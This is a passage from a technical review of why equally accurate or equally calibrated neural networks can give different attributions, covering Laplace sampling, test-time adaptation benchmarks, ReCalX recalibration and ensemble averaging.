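In *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026) give a clear example of equal predictions with different explanations. Grid operators use classifiers to recognise voltage disturbances, such as sags (temporary drops), swells (temporary rises) and flicker (repeated fluctuations). The researchers started with one convolutional network that had 98.2% accuracy on simulated signals and drew 100 networks from a Laplace approximation around it. The sampled networks' accuracy also averaged 98.2%, with a standard deviation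 of 0.9 percentage points.

One test signal contained both flicker and a sag. Three of the sampled networks classified it correctly as "Flicker+Sag", with comparable accuracy and predictive entropy. Predictive entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the classes, and is zero when the model is certain. The networks' occlusion maps differed on whether the sag, the flicker or both determined the classification. An engineer who saw only one of these maps could not know that the other two were equally defensible.

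Performance is equal partly because Chen, Yu and Muttaqi chose the width of the bell curve so that the samples would match the original network's accuracy and entropy. Their settings limit the standard deviation of each weight to about 0.003. Even small changes to the weights of one trained network can therefore change which disturbance an explanation highlights. But this evidence comes from one chosen signal, and the study doesn't report how often such disagreements occur.

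Because the signals are simulated, we know exactly where the disturbance is. The table shows the share of the attribution that fell inside it.

| Disturbance | Original network | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sag | 0.580 | 0.643 | 0.604 | 0.581 |
| Swell | 0.449 | 0.609 | 0.598 | 0.497 |
| Oscillatory transient | 0.639 | 0.727 | 0.684 | 0.627 |
| Interruption | 0.340 | 0.324 | 0.261 | 0.171 |
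| Average of all 15 types | 0.671 | 0.691 | 0.681 | 0.663 |

The 5th percentile map improves the average by 0.020 (95% confidence interval 0.018 to 0.022). Almost all of this improvement comes from the first three rows. Eight of the 15 types fill nearly the whole signal, so any map scores close to 1, and three others are so brief that every map scores below 0.04. The 5th percentile map has a slightly lower IoU than the original network's map (0.710 against 0.718).

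Occlusion explains interruptions poorly, however many networks are sampled. It replaces one cycle of the signal with zeros, but the voltage during an interruption is already near zero, so covering the disturbance barely changes the signal.

The method is also slower. Each explanation takes 7,400 runs of the network, or 12.8 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 0.13 seconds for a single map.

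### Does the spread follow predictive uncertainty?

A Bayesian neural network already measures how uncertain its predictions are. If explanations varied only when predictions were uncertain, there would be little reason to compute the distribution of explanations as well.

In *Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks*, Grinwald, Bykov and colleagues (2022) found a close link, but for feature visualisations rather than attributions. Feature visualisations are artificial images that strongly activate a network's output for a class. They show what a network responds to in general and do not explain its decision about a single input.

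In their first experiment, the researchers drew ten networks with Monte Carlo dropout and showed them a photograph of a farm. Four classified it correctly, while the other six answered "barn" or "vegetable garden". Those six networks' farm visualisations mostly contained fur or animals, and the photograph had no animals in it. After the researchers pasted in a tiny sheep, all ten networks answered "farm". This is good evidence that the visualisations revealed a real difference between the samples, although also testing an unrelated pasted object would have been a useful control.

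Grinwald and colleagues measured the diversity of visualisations by training another network to place those with similar content close together, then calculating the variance of their positions. Across 100 sets of 100 sampled networks, the diversity of a set's visualisations had a correlation of 0.83 with its average predictive entropy.

Diversity also depended on the approximation. For networks that recognise types of place, a Laplace approximation produced the least diversity, MultiSWAG produced more, and dropout produced the most. MultiSWAG trains networks from ten different starting points and samples around each of them. With dropout, diversity increased as the dropout rate rose from 5% to 25%. The Laplace, MultiSWAG and 5% dropout versions had accuracies of 54.8%, 56.6% and 55.7%, so similar accuracy again went with quite different amounts of variation. Grinwald and colleagues trained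 a separate measuring network for each approximation, so the variances aren't strictly on one scale, but the images themselves suggest a similar order.

The link looks much weaker across individual inputs. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi tested whether predictive entropy and the spread of explanations could detect signals unlike the training data. They measured the spread as the average width between the 5th and 95th percentiles. The table gives the probability that an unusual signal scores higher than a normal one, where 0.5 is chance.

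| Unusual signals | Predictive entropy | Width of explanation band |
|---|---|---|
| Grid frequency of 47 Hz instead of 50 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Grid frequency of 52 Hz | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Recordings from a real grid | 0.61 | 0.73 |

A wrong frequency made the predictions less certain but hardly affected the spread of the explanations. With real recordings, the classifier stayed fairly confident while its explanations varied more. The real-grid group had only 104 short windows, with up to four from the same recording, so the figures are rough. Still, this pattern would be surprising if prediction uncertainty and explanation spread could substitute for each other.

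These results are compatible with the correlation of 0.83, which was calculated across sets of networks after averaging over many images. A set whose members differ a lot will tend to have both varied explanations and uncertain average predictions, but we can't infer from this which inputs have the least stable explanations. Experiments with retrained networks gave some evidence of a similar difference between results for pools of networks and results for individual loan applicants.

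A narrow band doesn't show that the prediction is right, either. When Chen, Yu and Muttaqi added mild noise to the signals, accuracy fell from 98% to 50%, but the band's average width rose only from 0.117 to 0.138.

### Samples around one trained network

The main weakness of the cheaper approximations is that all their samples come from the neighbourhood of one trained network. Retraining from other initial weights may end in a quite different place, with different explanations. If training can end in several solutions, the total variance of an attribution is

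$$\text{total}=\text{average variance within a solution}+\text{variance between the solutions' means}$$

A Laplace approximation around one network can measure only how much explanations vary within that solution. If the variance within each solution is 1 and the variance between the solutions' means is 3, the approximation captures a quarter of the total variance, so its estimate of the standard deviation is half the true value.

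The approximation can also miss variation near the trained network. Both voltage studies use a "diagonal" Laplace approximation, which treats every weight as independent of the others. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 patients, each with the same value, 1 or −1, in both temperature columns, and has trained a network whose logit is close to $x_1+x_2$. The data fix the sum of the two weights but not the difference between them. With a prior variance of 1, a full Laplace approximation gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.71, so attributions such as (1.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 1.7) are common. The diagonal version gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.10, which removes the variation that the overlapping features cause and keeps nearly every attribution close to (1, 1).

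Checking the predictions would not expose this error, because changing the difference between the two weights does not change any real patient's probability. A researcher could match the samples' accuracy and entropy to those of the original network, as Chen, Yu and Muttaqi do, and still get explanations that vary far too little.

The band between two percentiles contains a new sample with a known probability, provided that the new sample comes from the same approximation of the posterior. With 100 samples, for instance, the band from the 5th lowest to the 95th lowest value of a feature contains a new sample with a probability of 90/101, or 89%. This guarantee holds however bad the approximation is. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi call such explanations "confidence-calibrated". When they tested bands of this kind, dropout bands, for example, contained 82.1% of new dropout samples, exactly the share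 expected. They state that this does not compare the bands with the true posterior.

Approximations that take little compute don't always produce too little variation. In the experiment on types of place, dropout around one trained network appeared to produce more variation than MultiSWAG did from ten starting points. The amount depends on the dropout rate, which the developer chooses. We can't tell whether a given rate produces too much or too little variation without comparing the results with those from retrained networks.

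Nobody appears to have measured the gap directly for attributions. Chen and colleagues note that measuring it would require a suitable reference distribution of explanations. They cite earlier work that compared deep ensembles with a far more exhaustive method of sampling the posterior, but that work compared only predictions.

Grinwald and colleagues made the closest measurement, again with feature visualisations. They trained image networks of several widths with MultiSWAG and drew 100 samples around each of ten solutions. In narrow networks, the ten groups of visualisations were clearly separate, so samples around one solution would have missed most of the diversity. As network width increased, the variance between solutions fell and the variance within them rose, until the groups overlapped. The same trend appeared on three datasets. If attributions behave the same way, the gap should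 be smaller for wide networks, but no one seems to have checked.

How well a mean map locates the disturbance in a voltage signal does not show whether the networks behind it agree, because the score can be high or low either way. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi found that the mean map from five retrained networks had a lower IoU than the original network's map (0.699 against 0.718), and suggest that the five relied on different features. But with a smaller network and noisier signals, Chen and colleagues found that the ensemble scored higher (0.671) than a single network (0.651) or the Laplace approximation (0.652).

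Woerl and colleagues measured the signal-to-noise ratio of attributions from 30 retrained copies of ResNet18. A simple, direct test would be to draw 30 samples from the approximate posterior around one of those copies and calculate the same ratio. A much higher ratio would mean that the approximation misses much of the variation that retraining produces.

Chen, Yu and Muttaqi trained two networks with different seeds, drew Laplace samples around each, and explained the same two recordings of real voltage sags. All the maps concentrated on the sag, but the second network gave visibly more weight to the normal parts of the signal. They don't report whether either network's map fell inside the other's 90% band.

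## Whether calibration predicts stable explanations

Apicella and colleagues found that matching networks more closely on accuracy did little to make their image attributions more similar, but they did not match the networks on calibration. Bahumanya and colleagues recorded AUC, ECE and heatmaps in the same runs, so their benchmark is the most direct test so far of whether calibration predicts stable explanations.

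### Pathology networks at new hospitals

A network that finds tumours in tissue samples often performs worse at a hospital with a different scanner or stain. Test-time adaptation is meant to fix this by adjusting the network on the new hospital's unlabelled images. Bahumanya and colleagues compared 17 methods, including a control with no adaptation. They used two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B3), two transformers (Swin-T and ViT-B/16) and Phikon-v2, a large model trained on pathology images. The test images were lymph node samples from five hospitals and a separate set of bowel tissue in nine classes. They ran each combination with five or seven random seeds, for a total of 2,958 runs.

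For each run they measured the change in AUC, the change in ECE, and the Explanation Stability Index, which averages six similarity scores and is 1 if the heatmap has not changed. Their main explanation method was Integrated Gradients.

After controlling for the change in AUC, the rank correlation between the index and the change in ECE was 0.089, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the ranks. The correlation was positive, so if anything, more stable explanations went with slightly worse calibration. A regression gave a similar result. An AUC lower by 0.1 went with an ECE higher by 0.095, while an index lower by 0.1 went with an ECE lower by about 0.006.

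The table shows the average results for the control and seven of the adaptation methods.

| Method | Change in AUC | Change in ECE | Index, all networks | Index, EfficientNet-B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LAME | 0.000 | +0.027 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| T3A | −0.134 | +0.199 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SAR | +0.001 | 0.000 | 0.934 | 0.834 |
| ROID | −0.039 | +0.020 | 0.924 | 0.787 |
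| CoTTA | +0.001 | 0.000 | 0.900 | 0.776 |
| Tent | +0.001 | 0.000 | 0.849 | 0.482 |
| BN-Adapt | −0.016 | +0.010 | 0.786 | 0.479 |

LAME and T3A leave the body of the network frozen. LAME adjusts the output probabilities so that images with similar internal features get similar answers. T3A replaces the template that the last layer uses to recognise each class. The other methods change the body. For example, BN-Adapt recalculates the averages and variances that the network uses to normalise its internal signals, and Tent adjusts the scale and offset of those signals to make the predictions more confident.

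Bahumanya and colleagues call a run a silent failure if its AUC changed by less than 0.02 but its ECE rose by more than 0.05. Of the 54 silent failures, 31 came from LAME, 20 from T3A and three from all the other methods. A hospital that monitored only AUC and heatmaps would have missed the 51 failures from LAME and T3A, because their heatmaps had not changed at all.

### Little variation to correlate

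The paper reports a p-value of about one in a million for the correlation of 0.089, which is what 2,958 independent runs would give. The runs are not independent, because they come from only 30 pairings of a network with a set of test images, each repeated with different seeds and all 17 methods. If they carried as much information as 174 independent runs (one for each pairing and seed), the p-value would be about 0.24 and the 95% confidence interval would be −0.06 to 0.23. That interval would still rule out a strong relationship, but the positive sign could be due to chance.

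A bigger problem is that the index hardly varied in most of the runs. For the transformers and Phikon-v2, the researchers allowed only the last normalisation layers and the output layer to change, and the average index was at least 0.997. For the convolutional networks, the index was 1.000 under the control and the three methods that freeze the network body (LAME, T3A and SICL). These groups make up 1,866 of the 2,958 runs, or 63%. Average calibration also changed little. Thirteen of the 17 methods changed the average ECE by 0.002 or less, although increases and decreases can cancel out in an average. In a rank correlation, a difference between 0.998 and 0.999 also counts as much as any other difference between neighbouring ranks. The correlation within the 1,092 runs where a convolutional network's body could change would be more informative, but the paper does not report it.

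The analysis also uses the signed change in ECE, so improvements and deteriorations can cancel out. Suppose two runs change the heatmaps a lot, one raising the ECE by 0.05 and the other lowering it by 0.05, while two more runs change neither the heatmaps nor the ECE. The correlation between stability and the signed change would be zero, even though the heatmaps changed exactly when calibration did. Bahumanya and colleagues found a correlation of 0.33 between one measure of heatmap change and the absolute change in AUC, which hints that this cancellation matters, but they do not report the same calculation for ECE.

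They found correlations of 0.56 and 0.59 between the ranking of the 17 methods under Integrated Gradients and the rankings under Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. Most of this correlation could come from just four methods. If the control and the three frozen methods take the top four places under every explanation method, the expected correlation is 0.54 even if the order of the other 13 is random. The contrast between frozen and unfrozen methods is therefore secure, but the order among the unfrozen ones may be specific to Integrated Gradients.

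### Heatmaps of the old classifier

Bahumanya and colleagues acknowledge that perfect stability is partly expected when the body of the network is frozen. For T3A, however, a frozen body is not enough to keep the heatmaps the same. Let $h(x)$ be the features that the body computes for image $x$, and $w_c$ the template for class $c$. The logit and its gradient are

$$z_c=w_c\cdot h(x),\qquad \nabla z_c=\sum_k w_{ck}\,\nabla h_k(x)$$

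T3A rebuilds the templates from the features of test images that the network classifies confidently. If the template for "tumour" changes from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), the gradient changes from $\nabla h_1$ to $0.6\nabla h_1+0.8\nabla h_2$, and Integrated Gradients changes in the same way. The heatmap would keep its pattern only if the new template were a rescaled copy of the old one.

T3A lowered the average AUC by 0.134, so the new templates affected the decisions. Yet the index was 1.000 on all five networks, most likely because the software computed both heatmaps with the original templates. If so, both heatmaps explain the original classifier, not the adapted one. This is an inference from the reported scores, and checking the researchers' released code could confirm or refute it.

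LAME has a similar difficulty. Its final probabilities for one image depend partly on the other images in the batch, and a heatmap of the frozen network does not show their influence.

The silent failures are still a useful warning to a hospital that monitors such heatmaps, because it would be watching a part of the system that cannot change. But they are weak evidence about how calibration relates to explanations. Temperature scaling already shows that a model's confidence can change while its logit attributions keep their direction. Without LAME and T3A, only three of 2,610 runs were silent failures, too few to tell whether heatmaps usually change when calibration fails.

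### Equal scores after adaptation

Tent provides better evidence that equal scores do not guarantee similar explanations. Averaged over all five networks, it changed AUC by 0.001 and ECE by less than 0.0005, but on EfficientNet-B3 the index fell to 0.482. Unrelated heatmaps can score around 0.5, so very little of the original explanation may have survived. The averages would be misleading, though, if gains on other networks had cancelled out losses on EfficientNet-B3. CoTTA shows a milder version of the same pattern, with an index of 0.776 on EfficientNet-B3 and 0.839 on ResNet-50.

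The adaptation itself seems to cause the change. When Bahumanya and colleagues raised Tent's updates per batch from one to eight, the index fell steadily from 0.890 to 0.864, but changing the batch size had little effect.

The benchmark compares each network with its own adapted copy, which starts from the same weights. Two separately trained networks don't share that starting point, so we might expect their explanations to differ more. The benchmark doesn't measure how similar the explanations of two independent networks with equal ECE would be, but it shows that even closely related networks can explain their decisions differently.

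### Recalibrating one network

Some studies have found that better calibration improves explanations. An early one, *Calibrate to Interpret* (Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy, 2022), compared the heatmaps of image classifiers before and after recalibration. Temperature scaling lowered one network's ECE from 0.20 to 0.04. In initial trials, recalibration had little effect on heatmaps from Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT. Heatmaps changed most for two methods that hide parts of the image: RISE, which averages thousands of random masks, and Meaningful Perturbation, which searches for the smallest region whose removal lowers the score most.

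Recalibration also helped Meaningful Perturbation most. Hiding the pixels the method ranked highest then lowered the network's confidence faster, and its heatmaps for 150 small photographs changed much less when Scafarto and colleagues added slight noise. Most of the other methods did not become more stable under noise.

Part of this benefit may arise because Scafarto and colleagues had not fine-tuned the search settings. Meaningful Perturbation balances the class probability against penalties for large or ragged masks, so rescaling the probability changes that balance. Scafarto and colleagues suggest using calibration when tuning is not feasible.

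### Calibration on altered inputs

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) argue in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* that calibrating a network on ordinary inputs is not enough. LIME, SHAP and occlusion run the network on inputs with some features hidden, and its confidence on those inputs may be badly wrong even if it is well calibrated on the test set.

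Their main theorem is about the importance of features over a whole dataset. Let $f_S$ be the model when it can see only the features in a set $S$, and let $f_\emptyset$ be the model when every feature is hidden. The predictive power of $S$ is the amount by which revealing those features lowers the average log loss $L$:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\,L(f_\emptyset(X),Y)-\mathbb{E}\,L(f_S(X),Y)$$

Decker and colleagues prove that this splits into three parts:

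$$v(S)=\text{KL}\bigl(P_Y\,\|\,f_\emptyset\bigr)+I\bigl(f_S(X);Y\bigr)-C(f_S)$$

The first part measures how far the model's output with the whole input hidden is from the true class frequencies $P_Y$. The middle part, the mutual information, measures how much the output $f_S(X)$ reveals about the label $Y$. The last part is a calibration error. For each output, it is the KL divergence between the actual class frequencies of the inputs that receive that output and the output itself, and these divergences are then averaged. Because it uses KL divergence, this error is on a different scale from ECE.

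For example, suppose two classes are equally common and the model gives each a probability of 50% when every feature is hidden. With only feature A visible, the model is always 90% confident but right 70% of the time. With only feature B visible, it is 60% confident and right 60% of the time.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.082 | 0.020 |
| Calibration error | 0.154 | 0.000 |
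| Predictive power | −0.071 | 0.020 |
| Predictive power at temperature 2.4 | 0.082 | 0.013 |

Feature A provides four times as much information as B, but overconfidence makes A look worse than useless. Dividing all the logits by 2.4 puts the features in the right order.

The theorem for a single decision is much weaker. Let $\phi$ be the attribution, $\phi^*$ the attribution if the model were perfectly calibrated on every altered input, $d$ the number of features and $C_{\max}$ the largest calibration error over all sets of visible features. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

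$$\frac1d\,\|\phi-\phi^*\|^2\le 2C_{\max}+\sqrt{8\log(1/\delta)}$$

For a probability of 95%, the square root alone is about 4.9. A SHAP value for a probability lies between −1 and 1, so two of them can differ by at most 2, and the left-hand side is at most 4. The bound therefore holds at 95% for any two explanations, whatever the calibration error. It would also be only an upper limit on the damage, so it can't prove that poor calibration damages any particular explanation, and the argument for that claim depends on the experiments.

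### ReCalX

The remedy that Decker and colleagues propose, ReCalX, replaces the single temperature of ordinary temperature scaling with one for each level of hiding. *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025), an earlier paper on the method, sets out the steps:

1. Divide the share of hidden features into ten ranges, from 0–10% to 90–100%.
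2. For each range, take a set of labelled inputs and hide random features in each one. (The experiments used 200 inputs with ten versions of each.)
3. Find the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on these altered inputs.
4. Whenever the explanation method queries the model, divide the logits by the temperature for the share of features hidden in that query.

As with ordinary temperature scaling, the model still predicts the same class for every input. An attribution can change, though, because it combines the model's outputs on inputs with different shares of their features hidden, and those outputs are scaled by different temperatures.

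The table shows the largest calibration error each of four image classifiers reached when Decker and colleagues hid varying amounts of the image by replacing pixels with zeros.

| Model | Uncalibrated | One temperature | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| Vision transformer | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

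Ordinary temperature scaling made the vision transformer worse and raised the largest error in seven of eight tests on tabular data. This can happen if a network is underconfident on complete inputs and overconfident on altered ones, because a temperature that corrects the underconfidence makes the overconfidence worse. ReCalX lowered the largest error in every test, by 7% to 97%.

Decker and colleagues also tested whether the explanations improved. They ranked the features of tabular datasets by SHAP, removed the top ones and retrained the model. If the ranking is good, the loss should rise sharply. On a dataset about electricity prices, removing the top three features raised the loss by 33% with ReCalX and 24% without it. Wherever the two rankings differed, the ReCalX ranking led to a larger loss.

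They also measured how much explanations changed when they altered the image very slightly. ReCalX reduced the average change by 3% to 23% in all 24 combinations of model, explanation method and way of hiding pixels. LIME and the version of SHAP they used involve random sampling, so some of the change may be noise. But ReCalX also reduced the change for feature ablation, which hides one part of the image at a time and needs no sampling.

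In the earlier paper, Decker and colleagues compared heatmaps with records of which parts of a photograph people consider important. For SHAP heatmaps, the rank correlation with these records rose after recalibration from 0.164 to 0.240 for DenseNet and from 0.126 to 0.172 for a vision transformer. The share of positive attribution inside a box around the labelled object rose only slightly, from 36% to 38% for DenseNet.

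The method applies one temperature to all sets that hide the same number of features, even if the model is overconfident on one set and accurate on another. In the example with features A and B, the shared temperature improved the result for A but lowered B's predictive power from 0.020 to 0.013. Correcting the confidence also changes what the attribution explains. If the original model was 90% confident when it saw only feature A, an attribution that uses the corrected confidence is a better guide to the data but no longer describes the model's raw outputs.

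### Perfect calibration without agreement

The findings of the pathology benchmark and ReCalX are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Bahumanya and colleagues measured calibration on complete images and mainly used Integrated Gradients, which does not hide features. Decker and colleagues measured calibration on inputs with hidden features and used explanation methods that depend on such inputs. They also compared each model's explanations with its own from before recalibration, not with another model's.

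These differences matter in the example of the hospital with two identical temperature columns. If half the records are (1, 1), half are (−1, −1), and the predictions are right 88% of the time, the models with logits $2x_1$, $2x_2$ and $x_1+x_2$ all have an ECE of zero.

Hiding $x_1$ by setting it to zero lowers the confidence of $x_1+x_2$ to 73%, although the model is still right 88% of the time. The model is therefore miscalibrated on altered records despite its perfect ECE on the test set. ReCalX would correct this error.

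The model $2x_1$ has no such error. When we hide $x_1$, it gives every patient a probability of 50%, which is correct for a model that can no longer distinguish the classes. Hiding $x_2$ doesn't change its output. The model is perfectly calibrated whichever features are visible, and so is $2x_2$, so ReCalX would not change the outputs of either. Yet for a patient with a 1 in both columns, the SHAP attributions are still (2, 0) for the logit of $2x_1$ and (0, 2) for the logit of $2x_2$.

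This agrees with the theorem. If a model is perfectly calibrated on all altered inputs, the predictive power of a set of features equals the information that the model's output carries about the label. When only $x_2$ is visible, the output of $2x_1$ carries no information about the label, while the output of $2x_2$ carries all that is available. Calibration can make each attribution a better measure of what one model gets from its features, but two models may get the same information from different features.

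ReCalX could still bring the explanations of real networks closer together. Calibration errors differ between networks. For most of the image classifiers, the errors grew as more pixels were hidden, but for ResNet50 they were largest when few pixels were hidden. Some of the disagreement between two networks' SHAP maps may come from these errors, in which case recalibrating both networks would reduce it. Nobody seems to have tested this.

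The comparison with human judgements gives only a hint of how similar the DenseNet and transformer maps are. If the two maps shared only what they have in common with the human map, the correlation between them would be roughly the product of their correlations with the human map. That product rises from 0.02 before recalibration to 0.04 after. An increase this small would be negligible, but the two networks' maps may well share more than human judgements capture.

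### Calibration and disagreement about labels

*Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (Cavus, 2026) studies calibration across sets of models that perform about equally well, but it measures disagreement about labels, not explanations. Cavus trained up to 20 models on each of nine credit-risk datasets, kept those with an AUC within 5% of the best, and measured how often the other models labeled an applicant differently from the best one.

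Recalibrating each model separately generally reduced disagreement. For the less common class of applicant, it fell from 13.8% to between 8.4% and 9.8%, depending on the calibration method. But on two small datasets, where the models were already well calibrated, recalibration increased both the expected calibration error (ECE) and the disagreement. Cavus attributes this to overfitting, since these datasets had only 200 to 264 records available for calibration.

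This doesn't show that the models' explanations also became more alike. Platt scaling, one of the methods in the study, passes each model's probability through an increasing curve, so it does not change the direction of a gradient. The same is true of temperature scaling with two classes. For any two models that have gradients, the cosine similarity between those gradients therefore stays the same, even if the scaling removes every disagreement about labels.

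### Bayesian methods and ensembles

Deep ensembles are known for good calibration, which the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists among their strengths. To test whether better calibrated methods also have more consistent explanations, researchers could score ensembles, dropout and Laplace approximations on both ECE and explanation agreement. No such study seems to have been published.

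Chen, Yu and Muttaqi's study of voltage disturbances comes closest to testing this. They compared a single network with Laplace, dropout and ensemble versions whose accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of the single network's. The single network's heatmap placed 67.1% of its attribution inside the disturbance, while the mean heatmaps of the dropout and ensemble versions placed 62.8% and 62.5% there. Networks with nearly equal accuracy again had different explanations, but the study does not report ECE for this comparison, and the share of attribution inside the disturbance does not measure how well two heatmaps agree.

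Ranking such methods by ECE may not show which ones give more stable explanations. The survey also covers the last-layer Laplace approximation, which keeps the network body fixed and randomly samples only the final layer's weights. This can change the model's confidence, but every sample computes the same internal features, so the explanations may vary very little. An ensemble of separately trained networks could reach the same ECE with much more varied explanations.

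For ordinary networks, the test would need little new training. Anyone with a pool of retrained networks, like those of Apicella and colleagues, could calculate each network's ECE on complete images and on partly hidden ones, then check whether pairs with similar values have more similar attributions. Each network would appear in several pairs, so the analysis should not treat the pairs as independent.

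## Averaging explanations, and whether agreement means they are right

Two perfectly calibrated networks can still rely on different features. A more direct way to make explanations agree is to train several networks and average their attributions. Averaging makes the explanations more stable, but it doesn't ensure that they are correct.

### What averaging removes

Suppose the attribution from network $m$ is

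$$a_m=\mu+e_m$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all the networks that a training procedure could produce and $e_m$ is the part peculiar to this one. If these parts are independent and have total variance $v$, the average of $n$ attributions has variance $v/n$. The expected squared distance between two such averages, each from its own set of networks, is then $2v/n$ instead of $2v$. With ten networks in each average, the typical distance falls to about a third.

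The signal-to-noise ratios that Woerl and colleagues measured show what this could mean for images. Averaging $n$ maps multiplies the squared ratio by $n$, so the cosine similarity between two averages is about

$$\frac{n\,\text{SNR}^2}{1+n\,\text{SNR}^2}$$

For the plain gradients of ResNet18, with a ratio of 0.59, this gives 0.26 for single networks, 0.78 for averages of ten and 0.91 for averages of thirty.

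Averaging does not remove an error that all the networks share. Let $t$ be the correct attribution and $b=\mu-t$ the shared error. The expected squared error of the average is $\|b\|^2+v/n$. If $\|b\|^2=1$ and $v=4$, this error is 5 for one network, 1.4 for ten and 1.04 for a hundred. Two averages, each over a hundred networks, would be almost identical, and both would still contain the shared error $b$.

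The shared error may come from the explanation method. Kamp and colleagues counted how often each kind of word and each position ranked as most important across ten fine-tuned copies of a language model. The totals still differed between attribution methods, so at least some of the methods have a bias that averaging over seeds does not remove.

Agreement between explanations may also come from the data and how models handle them. For example, five models in González's study gave most of the attribution to a nearly useless gene feature, and averaging their explanations would have preserved the mistake.

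### Making ensemble members cheaply

Ley and colleagues tested how many networks to average by training 1,000 small networks on each of five financial datasets, changing only the initial weights. They grouped the networks into 50 ensembles that shared no networks and compared the explanations of every pair of ensembles. Their strictest score is the probability that an applicant's top five features and their signs stay the same when one ensemble replaces another.

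Ordinary ensembles improved steadily as they grew. With plain gradients on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the median score rose from 50% for single networks to 95% for large ensembles. Other datasets were harder. On HELOC, which concerns home equity loans, raising the score from about zero to 40% took 12 networks.

Ley and colleagues also tried two ways to get more ensemble members out of each trained network. The first makes many copies of the network, adds small random noise to the weights or biases of one layer in each copy, and averages the copies' outputs. On HELOC, using 20 noisy copies of each network raised the average share of top-five features that two networks had in common, with the same sign, from about 0.62 to 0.74. Noise helped only when it was added to the first layer.

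The second way joins two trained networks, with weights $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$, by a curve along which the loss stays nearly constant:

$$\phi(t)=(1-t)^2\omega_1+2t(1-t)\theta+t^2\omega_2$$

Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the curve avoids regions of high loss, so each value of $t$ between 0 and 1 gives another usable network. Ley and colleagues trained the endpoints and the curve together, which they say takes as much computation as training two separate networks.

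The table gives the strict score, in percent, for ensembles of four trained networks. The explanation method is SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly noisy copies of the input.

| Dataset | Features | One network | Ordinary ensemble | Weight noise | Curves | Curves and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 23 | 6 | 25 | 43 | 39 | 55 |
| German Credit | 70 | 1 | 9 | 12 | 12 | 17 |
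| Adult Income | 6 | 29 | 48 | 54 | 53 | 61 |
| Default Credit | 90 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 57 | 75 | 76 | 82 | 83 |

Using curves and noise together was best on every dataset here. It also required training fewer networks. With plain gradients, it reached 40% on HELOC with two networks instead of 12, and passed 60% on Adult Income with four instead of 20. The gains were less consistent with a version of SHAP for neural networks. On German Credit, the combined method only matched the ordinary ensemble, at 27%, and curves alone did worse, at 22%.

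Even at the best scores, explanations disagree a lot on datasets with many features. In the Default Credit data, two ensembles would still give an applicant a different top five about nine times in ten. Agreement was much higher on a looser measure, with two ensembles sharing 75% of their top five features on average.

Ley and colleagues found that as weight noise increases, explanations can keep becoming more similar while accuracy falls. They therefore chose the noise level that increased similarity the most without lowering accuracy by more than one percentage point. A developer who tuned the noise for agreement alone could end up with consistent explanations of an inaccurate model.

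The starting level of disagreement may be unusually high in these experiments. Ley and colleagues left out dropout and weight penalties because these might have made the networks' explanations less varied. They also used one set of training settings per dataset, so the results don't show whether ensembles with different settings or architectures would agree. These methods save computation only during training, since every noisy copy and every point on a curve is another network to run when someone asks for an explanation. Ley and colleagues list this extra computation as a limitation.

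### Ensembles that abstain

The selective ensembles of Black and colleagues give no answer when their members' votes are too close. The procedure for one input is:

1. Train $n$ networks with different random seeds and collect their predicted labels.
2. Count the votes for the two most popular labels, $n_A$ and $n_B$.
3. Test whether a fair coin would plausibly give a split as uneven as $n_A$ to $n_B$.
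4. If the p-value is at most $\alpha$ (0.05 in the main experiments), return the winning label. Otherwise abstain.

The ensemble then has at most an $\alpha$ probability of returning a label other than the one most such networks would choose. If two selective ensembles each abstain on a share $\beta$ of inputs, they give different responses at most $2(\alpha+\beta)$ of the time, counting an abstention as a response.

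Under the coin test, an ensemble of five or fewer members always abstains at this threshold, because even five identical votes have a p-value of $2\times(1/2)^5=0.0625$. With ten members, a vote of 9 to 1 has a p-value of 0.02 and passes, while 8 to 2 has a p-value of 0.11 and fails. The table shows how often ensembles abstained when their members differed by random seed.

| Members | Votes needed between two labels | Abstained, German Credit | Abstained, six other datasets |
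|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Impossible | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 9 | 29.1% | 2.6–5.9% |
| 15 | 12 | 20.5% | 1.8–4.2% |
| 20 | 15 | 16.5% | 1.4–3.6% |

The selective ensembles never contradicted one another on the inputs for which they made a prediction. Ordinary ensembles of 20, which always make a prediction, still had some disagreement on 15.5% of German Credit applicants and on 1% to 3% of inputs in the other datasets.

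On German Credit, attributions varied greatly between individual networks. Two networks explaining the same applicant shared 27% of their top five features, hardly more than the 20% shared when one network explained two different applicants. On a dataset of brain recordings, two networks explaining the same recording shared 12%, and one network explaining two different recordings shared 14%.

Averaging the gradients of an ensemble's members roughly doubled agreement on the main measures, and agreement kept growing as the ensemble got larger. Abstaining raised agreement noticeably further where abstentions were frequent, as on German Credit.

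Most of the improvement in explanations therefore comes from averaging, as expected, because the members vote on the label and not on the reasons for it. Ten networks could all refuse a loan for different reasons, and the ensemble would still return a refusal with full confidence. Brunet and colleagues' results for credit and insurance suggest that this could be common. A lender could instead hold the same vote on the most important feature and withhold the explanation if no feature wins clearly, but Black and colleagues did not test this rule.

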